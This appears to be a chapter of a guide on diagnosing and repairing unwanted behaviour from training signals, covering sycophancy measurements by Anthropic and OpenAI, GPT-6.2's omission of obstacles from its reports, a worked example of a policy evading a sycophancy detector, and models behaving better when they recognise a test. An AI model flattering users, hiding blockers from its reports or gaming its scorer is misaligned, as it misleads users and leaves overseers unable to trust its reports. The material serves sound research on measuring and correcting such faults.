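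Signals that each look harmless can also produce unwanted behaviour together, as OpenAI suspects happened with GPT-4o. Three changes have eight possible combinations, and testing them all takes a lot of training. A team can instead train four models: one with all three changes and three that each leave one out. Comparing them measures what each change does in the mix that users will get. This can fail if two changes each produce the unwanted behaviour on their own, because removing either one then makes little difference, and the team would have to remove both.

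Each quality should be plotted separately against both the weight and the amount of training, because a single average can hide a bad decline. If 18 of 20 test scores stay the same and two fall by 10 points, the average falls by only 1 point.

Checking many qualities makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows a change that isn't real. Rare behaviours also need large samples. A team needs about 3,500 conversations from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 9% to 11%, and about 23,500 to detect a habit doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%. More conversations don't remove the differences between repeated training runs, so two or three runs at the most important weights are more useful than one run at each of many weights.

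### Anthropic's measurement of sycophancy

Some of these tests should use realistic conversations to check behaviour that no signal rewards. For example, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. A classifier picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, for instance about a job or a partner.

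Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the conversations on whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion, and spoke frankly. Telling someone that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side of the story would count as sycophantic. This definition covers more than endorsing false beliefs, because in many such conversations nobody can check the facts.

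Sycophancy appeared in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the sample, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations. Anthropic worked on relationships first because they had the most sycophantic cases, even though spirituality had a higher rate.

Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. The sycophancy rate was 18% in conversations with pushback and 9% in those without. Anthropic gives the extra pushback as one reason for the high sycophancy rate in relationship advice, but it explains very little of that rate if pushback has the same effect on every subject. Six more points of pushback would then add only about half a point of sycophancy, while relationships were 16 points above the overall rate. Either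 pushback raises sycophancy far more in these conversations or something else matters more. The obvious candidate is users' one-sided accounts, which Anthropic also mentions.

The grader's errors also matter when a behaviour is uncommon. If a grader caught 80% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, a measured rate of 9% would mean a true rate of 5.3%. Anthropic's researchers refined the grading instructions and hand-checked a small set of results, using conversations that users had shared, but they warn that some errors remain.

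### What Anthropic changed in training

Anthropic's researchers listed the kinds of pushback that came before sycophantic answers, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. They used these patterns to write artificial relationship scenarios. In training, Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well each response followed the company's written principles.

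The follow-up test used real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, shared by users through the feedback button. The new model read part of each conversation as though it had written the earlier answers, then continued. This is a hard test because Claude tries to stay consistent with what it has already said. Claude Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate on relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6, and its rate was also lower on other subjects.

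In one of these conversations, a user asked whether some text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new training data contributed, because many other things changed between the two models and it had no version trained without the data. The test also used conversations where earlier models had failed, so a new model could score better just by failing in different places, and the test would miss new failures in conversations that earlier models handled well. Adding a random sample of ordinary conversations would address both problems. The halved rate is still encouraging, but it was measured on deliberately difficult conversations and doesn't mean that the 25% rate seen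 in ordinary use fell to 12.5%.

### Letting people use the model

People can notice a problem that nobody has written a test for. At OpenAI, experienced model designers who know its model behaviour guidelines well try models out in hands-on sessions it calls "vibe checks". Their unease about GPT-4o was a better guide than the user metrics.

Hands-on testing works best for fairly common problems. In 30 conversations, a tester has a 94% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 9% of them, but only a 3% chance of seeing one that occurs in 0.1%. Testers should compare the new model with a version trained without the added signal, and shouldn't know which is which. They should also include long conversations, since some sycophancy appears only after the user objects.

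When a tester says that something feels wrong, the next step is to measure it. For example, the team could measure "too eager to please" as the share of bad plans that the model praises, then compare that share across trained versions of the model. The last step is a small live test, which needs measures that the new signal doesn't reward.

### GPT-5's sycophancy reward

If these tests reveal a quirk, one possible repair is a counter-signal, a new reward that penalises it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes using one against sycophancy. OpenAI collected responses to conversations representative of real use, scored each for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal in training.

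On a fixed set of prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and gpt-5-main, the fast model that answers most questions in ChatGPT, scored 0.052, which is 64% lower. The slower reasoning model scored 0.040. In an early live test, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with GPT-4o. The live results make it unlikely that the model had improved only on prepared prompts. They don't show how much of the drop came from the reward, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

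The measured reduction could also overstate the real one if similar scorers graded the training and the tests, and OpenAI doesn't say how the two scorers were related. An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 30% of a model's answers endorse a user's mistake, and the existing reward gives endorsing it 0.25 points more than correcting it. A detector catches 80% of the endorsements and subtracts 1 point from each one it catches.

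| Optimisation pressure | Endorsements the detector sees | All endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24% | 30% |
| $\beta = 4$ | 1.4% | 20% |
| $\beta = 8$ | 0.1% | 39% |

At $\beta = 8$, the problem has got worse, but the detector detects almost none of it because the policy has moved to the kinds of endorsement that the detector misses. Human labels on a sample of the new model's answers would reveal this, as would a second scorer with different weaknesses.

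### Did the sycophancy reward make GPT-5 cold?

Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. The new penalty on sycophancy could plausibly have contributed. If warm answers also tend to be sycophantic, the penalty makes warmth less common, even when the scorer doesn't mark down warmth itself. But the system card has no measure of warmth, and OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained without the sycophancy score. The change of model also altered much else, and some of those users had grown accustomed to GPT-4o's flattery, so an ordinary friendly answer may have felt cold by comparison.

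The evidence therefore doesn't establish a link. It isn't even clear that OpenAI had pushed too hard against sycophancy. The commentator Mowshowitz, reviewing the launch in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, thought the sycophancy "still isn't great". A model can be both too cold and too agreeable, for example by approving a poor plan in flat, formal prose.

OpenAI could test the mechanism by scoring four versions of an answer to a mistaken user: a warm endorsement, a plain endorsement, a warm correction and a plain correction. If the warm correction scores worse than the plain one, the reward discourages warmth directly. If they score equally, warmth could still decline because the policy's own answers tend to be warm when they endorse the user's mistake. Two training runs, one with the score and one without, would show how much warmth changed.

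### GPT-6.2 and unreported obstacles

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. On two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour in a section headed "Blocker Deception".

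A user who relies on an agent's report may care more about these two tests than about all the others. If the agent doesn't mention that it never found the sales figures, the user may send off a forecast based on guesses.

No known published evidence ties the change to a particular reward. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that the model writes more concisely by default. One hypothesis is that training for brevity might make it drop the sentence about the missing file, much as the length penalty removed hedges in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. But a reward for completed tasks could have the same effect if a report with no stated problems looks more complete to a judge. The cause may also be in the fine-tuning data.

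A simple way to test the length hypothesis is to ask the old and new models for reports of the same length. If the new model still omits more obstacles, length isn't the whole explanation. Training one model without the length terms and another without the completion reward would be more conclusive.

OpenAI had trained against similar behaviour before. It trained GPT-5's reasoning model on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, some with disabled tools and others with missing inputs, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do them. The model gave deceptive answers less often than its predecessor, o3, when browsing tools were broken (11%, down from 61%) and when an image was missing (9%, down from 87%). Both tests closely resemble the training tasks. The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, a public benchmark of unanswerable questions, where the model recognised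 53% of cases in which it should abstain, up from 44%. OpenAI hasn't published whether GPT-6.2's training used the same reward.

The stable scores also call for some caution, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than its predecessor did. Mowshowitz thinks tests become more misleading as models improve, and so takes similar scores as a sign of decline. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is a good reason to check samples of real work as well.

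### Choosing a repair

The main repairs differ in how quickly they work and in what else they can damage.

| Repair | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Add an instruction at deployment | Hours of work and no training | The habit stays in the model and returns wherever the instruction is missing |
| Lower the signal's weight | Trial runs to find a weight, then retraining | The habit may hardly change until the weight is too low for the signal to be useful |
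| Remove the signal | Retraining | Faults that the signal was catching come back |
| Filter the data | A reliable detector, then retraining | The filter misses variants and discards good examples |
| Add a counter-signal | A tested scorer, then retraining | The new signal has quirks, and the policy learns what its scorer misses |

Giving the model an instruction is useful while the team looks for the cause. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced GPT-6.2's omissions, but these don't help people who use the model through another product. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI describes system prompts as easy to change but more limited in their effect than further training.

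An instruction that corrects a model's behavior can mislead a team about what caused the problem. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt in April 2025, the software developer Simon Willison compared the old and new versions. The new one dropped a request to match the user's "vibe" and told the model to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the deleted request had not caused the sycophancy, although it had looked like the cause.

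A model keeps what it has learned from a signal after the signal is removed from training, so the team has to go back to a checkpoint from before the signal or train the behavior away. Removal is the best choice when the trial runs show little benefit from the signal, because it introduces no new proxy. If the benefit is real, a lower weight is worth trying, though in Meta's tests safety violations rose by about the same amount at both weights. When the benefit and the harm come from different kinds of conversation, the team can keep the signal only for the prompts where it helps.

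Filtering works well for habits that are easy to recognise and come from the examples themselves. It is a poor substitute for fixing a reward, because a policy that still gets a higher reward for a habit can learn it again. A list of banned words may also be incomplete, as in the goblin case. Flattery is much harder to filter than a word, because the same sentence of praise may be deserved in one conversation but not in another.

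A counter-signal makes most sense when the fault existed before the new signal was added, because removing the new signal wouldn't fix it. Sycophancy in ChatGPT is an example, since the GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. The counter-signal needs the same tests as any other added signal, starting with the edited pairs. The team should also keep testing later models for the fault, because a fix that worked in one model may not last through the next round of training.
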